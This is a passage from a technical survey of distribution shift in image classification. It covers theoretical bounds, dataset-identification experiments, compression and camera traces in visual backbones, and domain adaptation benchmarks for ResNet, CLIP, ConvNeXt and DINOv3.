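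General-purpose backbones such as DINOv3 aren't trained to hide the domain, so these limits don't cap their accuracy. But if class frequencies differ between domains, the distribution of any features that separate the classes must differ too. For example, a perfect backbone might output one number for every image of class A and another for every image of class B. If class A makes up 50% of source images and 90% of target images, a domain classifier that labels every A "target" and every B "source" is wrong only 30% of the time. The divergence is then 0.8, and the Ben-David bound allows a target error of up to 40%, even though the actual target error is zero. This is one reason to be careful with experiments that test whether a network can recognise which dataset an image came from.

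### When one classifier can be right in both domains

The favourable case is covariate shift with features that keep everything needed to determine the label. A single classifier is then optimal in both domains, but training on source images may still fail to find it, as with the mugs and tables.

Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, worked out exactly when it must succeed. They assume that the correct labels don't depend on the domain, that every class occurs in each domain, and that source images are unlimited. Under these assumptions, every classifier with the lowest possible source error also has the lowest possible target error if and only if the features keep all the information about the label and can take the same values in every domain. The values need not be equally common, so the perfect backbone in the last example meets both conditions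 even though its divergence is 0.8.

The condition on possible values matters because source labels give no information about regions of feature space that contain no source images. In the earlier example, a backbone outputs one number for the object and another for the camera. If every source image comes from a good camera, the second number never varies during training, so a probe can give it a large weight without making any errors on source images. That weight could then make the probe misclassify webcam images. In practice, training usually keeps weights small, which would probably prevent this. Ruan and colleagues therefore expect that the condition can be loosened for restricted classifiers such as linear ones.

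*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019) turned a similar idea into a training method. The method limits how much more common any feature value may be in the target domain than in the source, rather than making the two distributions equal. In the example with 50% and 90%, a limit of 1.8 times is enough to allow a perfect classifier. Wu and colleagues caution that training could still place target mugs among source scissors in feature space, since this too can satisfy the limit.

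### What web-scale pretraining might supply

Meeting these conditions requires some knowledge of the target domain. Ruan and colleagues proved that features chosen using only the source domain have no general advantage over features that are the same for every image. For each target domain outside the source's range where the chosen features do better, they do worse in many others.

They also tested this on PACS. They trained backbones with and without images from the target domain, then deliberately picked a classifier that fitted the source well and the target badly. The average log probability of the correct class, where zero is perfect, was −0.8 when the backbone had been trained on the target domain and −4.2 when it had not.

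Pretraining a backbone on the web may already supply this knowledge, because the web contains photographs, sketches and paintings of the same things. Ruan and colleagues argue that captions are especially useful. People tend to describe a sketch and a photograph of a dog in similar words, which name the animal and mostly leave out the style. A backbone that keeps the information that predicts the caption and discards the rest would come close to meeting both conditions, at least for classes that captions mention. CLIP's training teaches the backbone to keep that information but has no explicit step for discarding the rest.

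Ruan and colleagues' results with CLIP fit this account. They trained linear classifiers on several domains and tested them on one left out. To estimate the best achievable accuracy, they also trained CLIP's features further on labelled images from all the domains, including the test domain. On PACS, the original features reached 93.7% accuracy and the further-trained features reached 97.2%. On wildlife camera images, the figures were 36.9% and 76.5%. They suggest that CLIP's training data contained few such images.

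The evidence that captions are what matters is weaker. Ruan and colleagues compared CLIP with DINO, a predecessor of DINOv3 trained without text, and DINO did much worse. But DINO was trained on roughly 1.3 million ImageNet images and CLIP on 400 million captioned images, so CLIP's broader training data could explain the difference. DINOv3, which was also trained without captions, scores well on artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, so captions aren't necessary for good transfer to drawings and paintings, though they may still be an efficient way to get it.

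### Guarantees for domains nobody has seen

In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) assume that a single classifier does reasonably well in every domain of some family, and that the training domains are a random sample from that family. They show that, with enough training domains, one can learn a classifier that does nearly as well in most new domains from the family. The number required grows at most roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. For a probe on thousands of features, that could mean thousands of domains, whereas Office has three. Far fewer are enough when the domains resemble one another, but whether they do depends on the target domain.

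*Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) drops the assumption of a random sample. Its motivating case is a diagnostic tool built with data from large research hospitals and then used in a remote rural area. Data from each hospital rule out the classifiers that do badly there. Without some assumption about how the rural patients relate to the others, the data give no reason to prefer one remaining classifier to another. One can then guarantee only about the same performance on the rural patients as the worst remaining classifier, which may do very poorly if the hospitals all resemble each other and the rural area is different.

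They also proved that, in the worst case, a small set of labelled target examples doesn't reduce the amount of source data needed. The saving appears only once there are nearly enough target examples to learn from them alone. For a probe on 4,096 features and a tolerance of five points, that is on the order of 4,097 ÷ 0.05², or 1.6 million examples. The theorem describes the hardest problems that fit its assumptions, and real ones can be much easier. In Hoffman and colleagues' experiments on photographs of objects such as backpacks, 16 labelled webcam images helped raise accuracy from 54% to 72%.

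Theory can predict the size of a loss under much stronger assumptions. In *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington calculated the average error of a simple model with random features and normally distributed inputs. Shift raises the error when target inputs vary mostly in directions in which the training inputs varied little, and it can lower the error in the opposite case. Their model also reproduces the linear relation between source and target performance that researchers have observed in real classifiers. But photographs don't follow such simple distributions, and the calculation can't predict how many points of accuracy DINOv3 will lose on a particular hospital's scans. No backbone can guarantee accuracy in a target domain without assumptions about that domain. Experiments are needed to measure how much accuracy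 a backbone loses in the domains people care about.

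## Tests of whether features reveal an image's source

One of the easiest experiments to run on a set of features is to check whether they reveal which collection an image came from. It requires no labels for the objects, only a record of each image's source. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, called this test "Name That Dataset". They trained a linear SVM on 1,000 images from each of twelve well-known collections and tried it on 300 new images from each. With the best of four hand-designed descriptions of the images, it named the right collection 39% of the time, where guessing would give 8%. (With two collections, this is the domain classifier whose error rate gives an estimate of domain divergence.)

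Torralba and Efros took a classifier's success at identifying an image's source as a sign of bias, because no classifier could do better than chance if every collection were a fair sample of the same visual world. Some of the success was unsurprising, since one collection might have more city streets and another more countryside. But when they used only cropped images of cars from five collections, a classifier still identified the source 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

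They also measured how well classifiers worked across collections, using average precision. A car classifier ranks the test images from most to least likely to show a car, and scores 100% if all the cars come first. Car classifiers averaged 53.4% on their own collection and 27.5% on the others. Part of this drop reflects how hard each collection is, so it can't all be attributed to how recognisable the collections are. A classifier for people trained on ImageNet scored 20.7% on ImageNet and averaged 33.9% on the other collections, mainly because people were much easier to find in two of them.

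### Deep features on twelve collections

Tommasi and colleagues found in 2015 that deep features made image collections easier to tell apart than hand-designed features did. They compared the DeCAF features from Donahue and colleagues' network with SIFT, a hand-designed description similar to SURF. Their twelve collections included Office, ImageNet, and ETH80, a set of laboratory pictures of toys and other objects. The deep features would have made the collections harder to tell apart if, as one might hope, they had discarded the marks of each collection and kept the objects.

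A classifier could partly identify an image's source by recognising objects, since one collection, Animals with Attributes, contains only animals. Tommasi and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 40 classes that four collections share, with equal numbers of images per class. DeCAF features still revealed the source better than SIFT. With SIFT, the classifier confused some ImageNet images with those in Caltech-256, where objects often appear in a standard pose on a white background. It avoided many of these mistakes with DeCAF features.

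The same features were also much better for recognising objects across collections. When Tommasi and colleagues trained classifiers on 15 Caltech-256 images per class, accuracy on ImageNet was 15% with SIFT and about 56% with DeCAF features. On SUN, a collection of whole scenes, it rose from 9% to 20%. The features that revealed more about the source also transferred better, so success at naming the source does not directly measure how much accuracy is lost on a new collection.

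Tommasi and colleagues follow Torralba and Efros in distinguishing three causes of the differences between collections. *Capture bias* comes from the camera, lighting and viewpoint. *Category bias* comes from people using the same label for different things, or different labels for the same thing. *Negative bias* comes from differences in what else the collections contain, because a classifier learns what a cow is partly from pictures of things that are not cows.

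### Cars and cows

To see how these differences affect recognition, Tommasi and colleagues trained classifiers that each find one kind of object. The table shows the classifiers' average precision on ETH80 and on MSRCORID, a Microsoft collection with photographs of real objects. Random ranking would score about 5% for cars and 2% for cows. The DeCAF features here come from layer 7.

| Object | Training collection | Test collection | SIFT | DeCAF |
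|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | ETH80 | ETH80 | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| Car | ETH80 | MSRCORID | about 25% | 90.9% |
| Car | MSRCORID | MSRCORID | about 90% | 99.7% |
| Car | MSRCORID | ETH80 | 9.7% | 93.8% |
| Cow | ETH80 | ETH80 | 29.8% | 90.1% |
| Cow | ETH80 | MSRCORID | 2.0% | 5.3% |
| Cow | MSRCORID | MSRCORID | about 53% | 97.7% |
| Cow | MSRCORID | ETH80 | 2.4% | 10.4% |

With DeCAF features, a classifier trained on toy cars finds real cars almost as well as one trained on real cars. For cows in the same two collections, the features greatly improve recognition within each collection but barely help across them, so almost all of the loss from switching collections remains. Tommasi and colleagues suggest that cows are harder because they are living things that change shape and vary a lot in appearance. The 30 training images of cows may also have had too little variety to learn from.

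They also used two collections of busier scenes, SUN and PASCAL VOC. Results on these are harder to interpret because an image labelled "person" may also contain a car, and detecting the car then counts as an error. The DeCAF car classifier trained on PASCAL scored 14.5% on PASCAL, while the one trained on MSRCORID scored 43.6% there.

Tommasi and colleagues then examined negative bias by changing the test for cows. The cows still came from the new collection, but the other test images now came from the training collection. With DeCAF features, the classifier trained on MSRCORID improved from 14.1% to 69.4% on PASCAL's cows and from 10.4% to 47.4% on ETH80's. Much of its earlier error therefore came from ranking unfamiliar non-cow images above the cows. The classifier trained on ETH80 stayed at about 10%, so negative bias was not its main problem.

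Tommasi and colleagues conclude that negative bias persists regardless of the features used. This makes sense, because a classifier whose training images include no horses is unlikely to learn what separates a horse from a cow, even if the features make that possible. The size of the improvement may be misleading, though, because the cows in the changed test come from one collection and everything else comes from another. Any difference between the two collections could help to separate the cows from the rest.

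### Measuring the loss across collections

Earlier work had often reported the loss as a percentage of the score at home. Tommasi and colleagues object that this hides how good the classifier was to begin with, since a 75% loss means one thing when the home score is 100% and another when it is 25%. They propose a cross-dataset measure,

CD = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*D*/100)),

where *D* is the score at home minus the average score on the other collections, in percentage points. A value of 0.5 means no loss. For cows with SIFT, the ETH80 classifier loses 92.6% of its score and the MSRCORID classifier loses 82.0%. But the ETH80 classifier had only 29.8 points to lose, and the new measure puts its loss lower, at 0.57 against 0.61.

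The measure corrects that fault, but it depends only on *D* and so shares the weaknesses of the accuracy drop. For the classifiers trained on Caltech-256, it rises from 0.53 with SIFT to 0.58 with DeCAF features. Tommasi and colleagues interpret this as more serious bias, even though accuracy more than doubled on SUN and nearly quadrupled on ImageNet. The measure also reaches only 0.73 when accuracy falls from 100% to zero, although they describe its scale as running from 0 to 1.

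Their results allow a better comparison, because they also trained classifiers on the target collections with the same number of images. The DeCAF classifier trained on Caltech-256 scored 73.15% at home and 20.20% on SUN. A classifier trained on SUN managed only 30.05% there. If that is the reference,

73.15 − 20.20 = (73.15 − 30.05) + (30.05 − 20.20) = 43.10 + 9.85.

About 43 of the 53 points come from SUN being a harder collection, at least with these features and 15 training images per class. Distribution shift accounts for the other ten or so, which is still a third of the reference classifier's accuracy.

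Methods designed to correct for differences between collections gave mixed results. One learns weights common to all the training collections and a separate adjustment for each, then applies only the common weights to a new collection. With SIFT it usually beat a single classifier trained on all the images together, but with DeCAF features the single classifier usually won. Tommasi and colleagues also used noisy results from Bing image searches as training data, and found that selecting the most relevant images or sorting them into groups was no better than using them all. Self-labelling improved accuracy on both Caltech-256 and SUN, so target images were still useful for adaptation with these features. In each of ten rounds, the classifier labelled the target images and added the two it classified most confidently in each class to its training set.

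### Large collections from the web

The collections of 2011 and 2015 were small, and many had a narrow purpose. Liu and He (2024) repeated the test in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* with three much larger pretraining collections: YFCC, with 100 million Flickr images; CC, with 12 million captioned images from the internet; and DataComp, with a billion captioned images from a web crawl. They trained a modern convolutional network on a million images from each. It correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. Twenty volunteers, who could look through the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

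Liu and He also added three collections to the original three and tested all 20 possible trios. Accuracy exceeded 80% in 16 of them. The other four all included both DataComp and LAION, which come from the same web crawl.

A network with millions of parameters might memorise its training images. Liu and He checked this by dividing YFCC images at random into three sets and training a network to tell the sets apart. The network could memorise small sets perfectly but did no better than chance on new images, and with enough images the training failed. On the real collections, accuracy on new images rose from 72.4% with 10,000 training images per collection to 84.7% with a million. The network must therefore have found patterns that recur throughout each collection.

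Those patterns could still be trivial, such as traces of how a website compresses its pictures, which people do not notice. Liu and He tried to disrupt such traces by damaging all the training and test images. Accuracy was still 78.1% after heavy blurring, 75.1% after adding strong noise, and 68.4% after shrinking the images to 32 × 32 pixels. They concluded that the network was using more than low-level traces.

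These networks were all trained to identify an image's source, so their results do not show what general-purpose features contain. Liu and He therefore also trained a linear probe on a frozen backbone that had been pretrained on ImageNet without labels. The probe reached 76.2% accuracy, although the backbone had not been trained on any of the three collections. A backbone can thus retain a lot of information about an image's source without being trained to do so.

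### Content or image size

In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue that the test mostly detects differences in the images' original sizes. The web collections contain different mixtures of sizes, and resizing every image to 224 × 224 pixels for the network leaves different traces in a shrunken photograph than in an enlarged thumbnail. Blur and noise may not remove these traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou were suspicious partly because Liu and He's tiny network, with about 7,000 adjustable numbers, had scored 72.4%, far above the volunteers.

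They tested the idea with computer-generated textures that show no objects. When the textures were 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, three networks assigned between 75% and 83% of them to DataComp. When the textures were 640 × 640, a common size in CC, the networks assigned about half or more to CC and about a quarter to DataComp. This is good evidence that original size affects the networks' answers, though it doesn't show how much size matters when a picture also has recognisable content.

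Two other experiments are harder to interpret. Shrinking every image to 112 × 112 pixels and enlarging it again lowered accuracy from about 85% to about 70%, but this removes real detail as well as resizing traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou also trained networks on the difference between each original image and a copy that had been shrunk and enlarged. These networks reached 88% to 89%, slightly better than with ordinary images. But these difference images also show the outlines of objects, and may make the original size more obvious than ordinary resized photographs do.

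As an alternative to the test, Saleknia and Sabokrou propose grouping images without using the collections' names. They computed DINOv2 features, compressed each image's features to 20 numbers and sorted the images into three clusters of similar images. They then matched each cluster to a collection, choosing the matching that gave the highest score. The results for YFCC, CC and DataComp were as follows.

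| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.33% |
| Clusters of DINOv2 features | 46.95% |
| Linear probe on DINOv2 features | 66.91% |
| DINOv2 with its final stage retrained | 85.67% |

Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the collections differ much less in content than Liu and He's result suggests. To support this, they used another network to make sharper, higher-resolution copies of DataComp images. A linear probe distinguished originals from copies with 76.61% accuracy, although both had the same content. Clustering did no better than chance, at 50.01%.

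That experiment proves that a probe can succeed without any difference in content, but clustering could still miss a real difference. Suppose two collections each contain equal numbers of mugs and cars, all facing left in one collection and right in the other. Sorting the images into two clusters would probably separate mugs from cars, because clusters follow the largest differences among images. The clusters would then score 50%, even though the difference between the collections is easy to describe. Saleknia and Sabokrou tried every number of clusters from two to ten and the match to the collections stayed weak, but a difference like this could still go undetected.

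There is also direct evidence that the collections differ in content. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, used the same three collections and a network that identified an image's source 82.0% of the time. They then had another model write a one-sentence caption for each image and trained a classifier on the captions alone. It was right 63.8% of the time, or 66.1% with longer captions. A classifier trained on coloured maps of where objects and surfaces appeared was right 69.8% of the time. Image quality might influence a caption slightly, but it is unlikely to explain scores so far above the 33% expected by chance.

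Zeng and colleagues also passed the images through a network that compresses and rebuilds them, which should weaken traces of file format and size. Accuracy fell only to 77.4%. So the collections seem to differ in both content and low-level traces. We can't divide the 84.7% accuracy between the two, because either may be enough to identify the source of the same image. Liu and He were right that the network could use more than low-level traces, but their controls did not rule out a large contribution from image size.

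### From a recognisable source to a wrong label

The effect of source information on recognition accuracy depends less on whether it appears in the content or the pixels than on whether it correlates with the labels. A probe can ignore traces of the camera unless they help it classify the training images. If most of the mugs come from one camera and most of the scissors from another, the traces become a shortcut, like the colour of the table in the earlier example, and the probe may misclassify images when the cameras change. The same can happen with a pathology classifier if its features reveal the hospital and one hospital supplied most of the tumours.

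Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) separated these two situations in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* by changing how strongly they compressed images. They used 47 frozen backbones and classified each test image by the labels of the training images with the most similar features. When they assigned compression settings to the training images at random, accuracy was usually only slightly lower than when all images had the same setting. Then they gave training images of the correct class a different setting from the test image, and gave all other training images the test image's setting. Accuracy fell sharply for some backbones. It fell most for CLIP and similar models, and least for DINOv2 and others trained without labels or captions.

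Cameras had a similar effect. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used the features to match each photograph to its counterpart from the other camera. One backbone almost always found the right match when the wrong candidates came from the other type of camera, but its accuracy fell below 85% when they came from the same type as the query. These tests were deliberately unfavourable, but they show that information about the source can outweigh information about the object.

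The association can also reduce accuracy if it is present while the backbone is being trained. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned one of 22 compression settings to each ImageNet class. They applied it to a chosen share of the class's images, gave the rest random settings, and trained a ResNet-50 from scratch. Strong associations lowered accuracy on ordinary test images, while weak ones caused no noticeable loss. Accuracy rose on test images with the same association as the training images, because the model could still use the compression setting to predict the class. A test set from the source domain would therefore not have revealed the problem.

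Stojnić and colleagues also measured how well each block of the network revealed the compression setting. In a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet images, the setting became easier to detect through the first three of five blocks and then harder. In a network trained with a strong association, it kept getting easier to detect. Ordinary training had therefore taught the network to disregard much of the compression information its early layers detected.

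Ordinary backbones still seem to rely somewhat on these traces. Stojnić and colleagues added a linear layer to several of them and trained it to hide compression settings. This often improved accuracy on artificially damaged photographs, artistic renditions and sketches of ImageNet classes. The backbones most sensitive to the traces gained the most, while accuracy sometimes fell for DINOv2, which was less sensitive to begin with.

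They also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images with random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blurring, which made its features less informative about cameras and compression. Accuracy rose from 34.5% to 37.7% on the renditions and from 26.4% to 30.0% on the sketches, so the network still misclassified most images in both sets. Some of the gain may have come from training on greyscale images.

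## Benchmarks of domain adaptation with stronger networks

Features can reveal which collection an image came from without any loss of accuracy, so a more direct test is to try to recover the accuracy that seems to be lost, using domain adaptation. If a method that uses unlabelled target images raises accuracy on the target domain, the features had probably not removed the shift, because those images supplied information that the source images lacked. A gain of a point or two proves little, though, since unlabelled images can help slightly even where there is no shift, by showing how images group together.

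### Deep Domain Confusion

In *Deep Domain Confusion*, Tzeng and colleagues trained a network to classify source images while making its features similar in both domains. They measured the difference between domains with the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). In general, this is the largest gap between the two domains' averages that any function from a chosen family can produce. In their version it is the distance between the average features of the two domains:

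MMD = ‖ average of φ(*x*) over source images − average of φ(*x*) over target images ‖,

where φ(*x*) is the list of features for image *x*. With two features, the averages might be (0.6, 0.2) in the source domain and (0.3, 0.6) in the target domain. They differ by 0.3 and −0.4, so the MMD is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

Training then minimises a combined loss,

*L* = *L*_C + *λ* MMD².

The classification loss *L*_C penalises wrong or low-confidence predictions on labelled images, and *λ* sets the weight of the second term. Tzeng and colleagues used *λ* = 0.25, which would add 0.0625 to the loss in this example. If *λ* is too high, the network can lower its loss by moving all the features close together, which removes the differences between classes.

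For the shift from Amazon to Webcam, the procedure had three steps:

1. They took a copy of AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet and computed the MMD at each of its fully connected layers. It was smallest at layer 7, the last before the output.
2. They added a narrower layer after layer 7. They tried widths from 64 to 4,096 numbers and kept 256, which gave the smallest MMD.
3. They trained the whole network on images from both domains at once. The labelled Amazon images determined *L*_C, and the images from both domains determined the MMD.

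This network scored 59.4% on Webcam without target labels, against 52.2% for Donahue and colleagues' classifier. However, their classifier was linear and used fixed layer-6 features, while every layer of this network could change, so some of the 7.2-point difference may not come from adaptation. In Hoffman and colleagues' tests on 16 categories, moving from layer 6 to layer 7 alone added 3.8 points.

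A fairer comparison is with the same network trained without the MMD term. Tzeng and colleagues plotted both on one split of the data. The network without the term improved faster at first, then began to overfit the Amazon photos and finished lower. This suggests that some of the gain came from adaptation. The gain was also much smaller where little shift remained, with accuracy from DSLR to Webcam rising only from 91.5% to 92.5%.

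The MMD used here compares only averages. If the features are −1 and 1 in one domain and −5 and 5 in the other, both averages are zero, so the MMD is zero even though the domains differ. Later methods, such as domain-adversarial networks, compare the domains in more detail.

### A better backbone against a better method

Researchers needed larger collections than Office to compare these methods, and two became standard. Office-Home has about 15,600 images of 65 kinds of everyday object in four domains: Art, Clipart, Product and Real-World. DomainNet has nearly 600,000 images in 345 classes. Its six domains are photographs (called Real), clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and rough line drawings (called Quickdraw). Office-Home has 12 possible source-target pairs, and DomainNet has 30.

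For years, most adaptation papers used ResNet-50 or ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images. In *A Broad Study of Pre-training for Domain Generalization and Adaptation*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried other backbones without adaptation. They fine-tuned each network on photographs alone and tested it on the other domains.

On Office-Home, the best network was ConvNeXt-XL, a large convolutional network pretrained on 14 million images in 22,000 classes. It averaged 83.5%, compared with 72.8% for the best adaptation method with ResNet-50, even though that method had unlabelled target images. On DomainNet, the best network was ALBEF, whose pretraining included captioned web images. It averaged 50.3%, 5.5 points above the best adaptation method, even though that method had labelled images from five domains.

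These comparisons are between a new backbone and an old one, so they don't show that adaptation has become unnecessary. Kim and colleagues therefore also applied five adaptation methods to the new backbones. The most successful was CDAN (2018), a domain-adversarial network whose domain classifier also receives the predicted class. The source domain in this table is always photographs.

| Target domain | ResNet-50, source only | ConvNeXt-XL, source only | ConvNeXt-XL with CDAN |
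|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home: Art | 66.1% | 85.1% | 90.2% |
| Office-Home: Clipart | 49.0% | 74.0% | 84.6% |
| Office-Home: Product | 77.2% | 91.4% | 93.8% |
| DomainNet: clip art | 46.6% | 67.7% | 72.1% |
| DomainNet: infographics | 17.3% | 29.7% | 39.5% |
| DomainNet: paintings | 45.2% | 62.2% | 67.3% |
| DomainNet: Quickdraw | 6.5% | 11.4% | 13.9% |
| DomainNet: sketches | 35.3% | 55.5% | 63.4% |

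On Office-Home, changing the backbone added 19.4 points on average. CDAN then added another 6.0, removing more than a third of the remaining errors. So even the best of these backbones left some distribution shift, which adaptation with unlabelled images could partly correct. On Quickdraw, neither the backbone nor the adaptation helped much.

Kim and colleagues are probably mistaken in concluding that every adaptation method lowered accuracy on Office-Home's Clipart. The unadapted networks' scores for Art and Clipart are swapped between their two results tables, and the conclusion depends on the version in which Clipart is easier. Clipart was harder than Art for every network in their other tests, so the table here uses the version in which it is harder. With those scores, CDAN's largest gain on Office-Home is on Clipart.

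The outcome also depends on the adaptation method. With ConvNeXt-XL on DomainNet, CDAN raised average accuracy from 45.3% to 51.2%, while MDD, a newer method, lowered it to 42.8%. A researcher who tested only MDD might have concluded that no shift remained to correct.

Most of the backbone's advantage seems to come from its size and its larger pretraining dataset. Swin-T, a transformer about as large as ResNet-50 and pretrained on the same ImageNet images, averaged 67.3% on the three Office-Home targets, only about three points more than ResNet-50. On Clipart the two were almost equal, at 49.4% and 49.0%.

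### Smaller gains from adaptation

Papers on adaptation often differ in their training settings as well as their methods. *UDA-Bench* (Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker, 2024) reimplements a range of methods in one framework, with the same starting network and training procedure for each. It also compares five backbones of similar size, all pretrained on ImageNet. The results below are for classifiers trained without target images.

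| Source → target | ResNet-50: target accuracy | ResNet-50: drop (points) | Swin: target accuracy | Swin: drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art → Product (Office-Home) | 53.3% | 6.8 | 72.6% | 3.6 |
| Real → clip art (DomainNet) | 44.9% | 37.0 | 55.5% | 30.5 |
| Bird photographs → drawings | 52.6% | 28.4 | 58.9% | 28.9 |
| Places in the US → in Asia | 36.1% | 21.1 | 42.5% | 20.6 |

Swin was more accurate on every target, but for birds and places it was also more accurate on the source by about the same amount, so the drop in accuracy from source to target hardly changed.

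Adaptation helped Swin less than it helped ResNet-50. The best method's relative gain, which is the added points divided by the accuracy without adaptation, fell from 18% with ResNet-50 to 8% with Swin from Art to Product, and from 20% to 7% from photographs to clip art. This measure exaggerates the decline because the same number of points is a smaller percentage of a higher score. From Art to Product, 18% of 53.3 is about 9.6 points, and 8% of 72.6 is about 5.8. The error rates without adaptation were 46.7% for ResNet-50 and 27.4% for Swin, so adaptation removed about a fifth of the errors in both cases. From photographs to clip art, the share of errors removed fell from about 16% to 9%.

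These estimates are rough because Kalluri and colleagues tested on a tenth of each Office-Home domain, or about 390 images on average, which gives a single score a standard error of about two points. Still, the estimates suggest that a stronger backbone sometimes fixes some of the errors that adaptation would otherwise fix, and that sometimes adaptation removes about the same share of the remaining errors as it did with a weaker backbone.

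The accuracy drop from Art to Product also understated the shift. With ResNet-50, accuracy fell by 6.8 points but adaptation raised it by about 9.6, probably because product photos are easier to recognise than art.

In one set of tests on photographs of places, all four adaptation methods reduced accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained on places in the US scored 34.6% on places in Asia without adaptation and between 26.9% and 33.0% with it. Pretraining the network on a million photographs of scenes instead of a million ImageNet photographs raised accuracy without adaptation to 42.0%, so higher accuracy on places in Asia was evidently possible.

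The methods also gained little from additional unlabelled target images. Accuracy with a quarter of these images was usually within a point of accuracy with all of them, but doubling the labelled source images raised target accuracy by up to 10%. A small gain from adaptation may therefore reflect the limits of the method more than the size of the shift.

### CLIP, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2

Many current adaptation papers still provide little evidence about current features. For example, *VT-DUDA* (2026) uses ResNet-50 in its tests on Office-31 (also called Office) and Office-Home. Work with newer backbones mostly uses CLIP, and *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) notes that far fewer studies have adapted DINOv2.

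The most complete recent figures for CLIP come from a related task, domain generalization, in which a classifier trains on several source domains without any target images. Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, used ViT-B/16, a mid-sized version of CLIP. They held out each domain in turn as the target and trained on the others. The table gives averages over the targets.

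| Method with CLIP ViT-B/16 | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classification | 82.3% | 49.7% |
| Linear probe | 82.3% | 58.2% |
| Best earlier method | 87.7% | 63.6% |
| Lyou and colleagues' method | 93.2% | 75.8% |

On Office-Home, a probe trained on CLIP's features with labelled images from three other domains did no better than matching images to the class names. Retraining the image network raised accuracy over the probe's by 10.9 points on Office-Home and 17.6 points on DomainNet. CLIP's original features therefore fell well short of the accuracy achievable even without target images.

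Lyou and colleagues fixed one point for each class, using CLIP's features for the text "a photo of a" followed by the class name. They then trained the network to place all images of the class close to that point and to one another, whatever their style. With ResNet-50 on Office-Home, the text gave 79.0% and random points gave 76.6%. The gap was much larger on DomainNet, which has over five times as many classes, with 58.3% for the text and 36.4% for random points.

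Accuracy varies widely between target domains, which the averages do not show. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (Li, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports CLIP's zero-shot accuracy for each domain. On Office-Home it was 89.8% for Real-World photographs, 89.0% for Product, 82.9% for Art and 67.8% for Clipart. On DomainNet it ranged from 82.9% for photographs to 46.4% for infographics and 13.7% for Quickdraw. The paper's DomainNet average, 56.2%, is 6.5 points above the one in the table, perhaps because the text prompts or image preparation differed. A gap this large between two measurements of the same quantity is a reason to give little weight to small differences between papers.

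Fine-tuning on the other domains helped most where zero-shot accuracy was lowest. In the same comparison, fine-tuning CLIP with a method called MIRO raised accuracy from 13.7% to 24.6% on Quickdraw and from 67.8% to 75.7% on Clipart, but lowered it from 82.9% to 79.2% on DomainNet's photographs.

Adaptation methods that do use target images often use CLIP to teach a smaller network. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Vision-Language Prior* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) starts with a source-trained classifier and unlabelled target images, but no source images. It alternates between adjusting CLIP's text prompts, to increase the mutual information between CLIP's predictions and the classifier's on the target images, and training the classifier on a combination of both models' predictions. The classifier's training concentrates on images that lie between clusters, where the class is uncertain.

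An earlier version of this method averaged 83.1% over Office-Home's 12 pairs, according to *A Source-Free Approach for Domain Adaptation via Multiview Image Transformation* (2026), which reports 84.0% for its own method. That is only slightly above CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy with no training on the task. Many CLIP-based methods use CLIP's zero-shot predictions as provisional labels for the target images, and Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Vision-Language Models to Novel Domains*, attribute much of the improvement to these labels. When a weaker network improves this way, some of the gain comes from CLIP's knowledge, so not all of it should be counted as a correction for shift.

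SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 were tested on other datasets. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) continued training both backbones without class labels, then fitted probes to the new features. On wildlife images from outside the training conditions, SigLIP 2's F1 score rose from 11.3 to 21.4. F1 combines how many animals of a species the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that species. On satellite images, SigLIP 2's accuracy for the worst-scoring group rose from 30.0% to 36.8%. DINOv3's gains were similar in size. Both backbones could therefore supply better features for these images than their original ones. However, accuracy within the training conditions may have risen too, so the gains can't be attributed entirely to better handling of the shift.

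None of these results includes a reference model trained on the target domain, so the lowest scores are hard to interpret. CLIP's 13.7% on Quickdraw could mean that its features handle rough drawings badly, or that many of the drawings are unrecognisable. MIRO's 24.6% shows that some of the errors were avoidable, but not how many.

Maracani, Camoriano and colleagues (2023), in *Key Design Choices for Double-Transfer in Source-Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, come closest to supplying such references, for backbones pretrained on ImageNet or its larger version. They trained linear probes on 500 backbones, using 80% of the images in each of 23 domains, and tested each probe on the remaining 20% and on the other domains of the same dataset. Nearly every domain serves as both source and target, so the score of a probe tested on its own domain is also the reference for probes trained on other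 domains and tested on that one. Their plots show averages over all the domains, but they also released the full results, which readers could use to calculate the drop in score for each pair of source and target.

Accuracy within a domain and accuracy across domains both rose roughly linearly with the backbone's ImageNet accuracy. Together with the choice of pretraining dataset, ImageNet accuracy explained about 85% of the variation between backbones within a domain and 94% across domains. Better general-purpose features improved results on new domains, but they also raised the within-domain accuracy used as the reference, so not all of the cross-domain improvement can count as a reduction in shift.

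### Wrong labels

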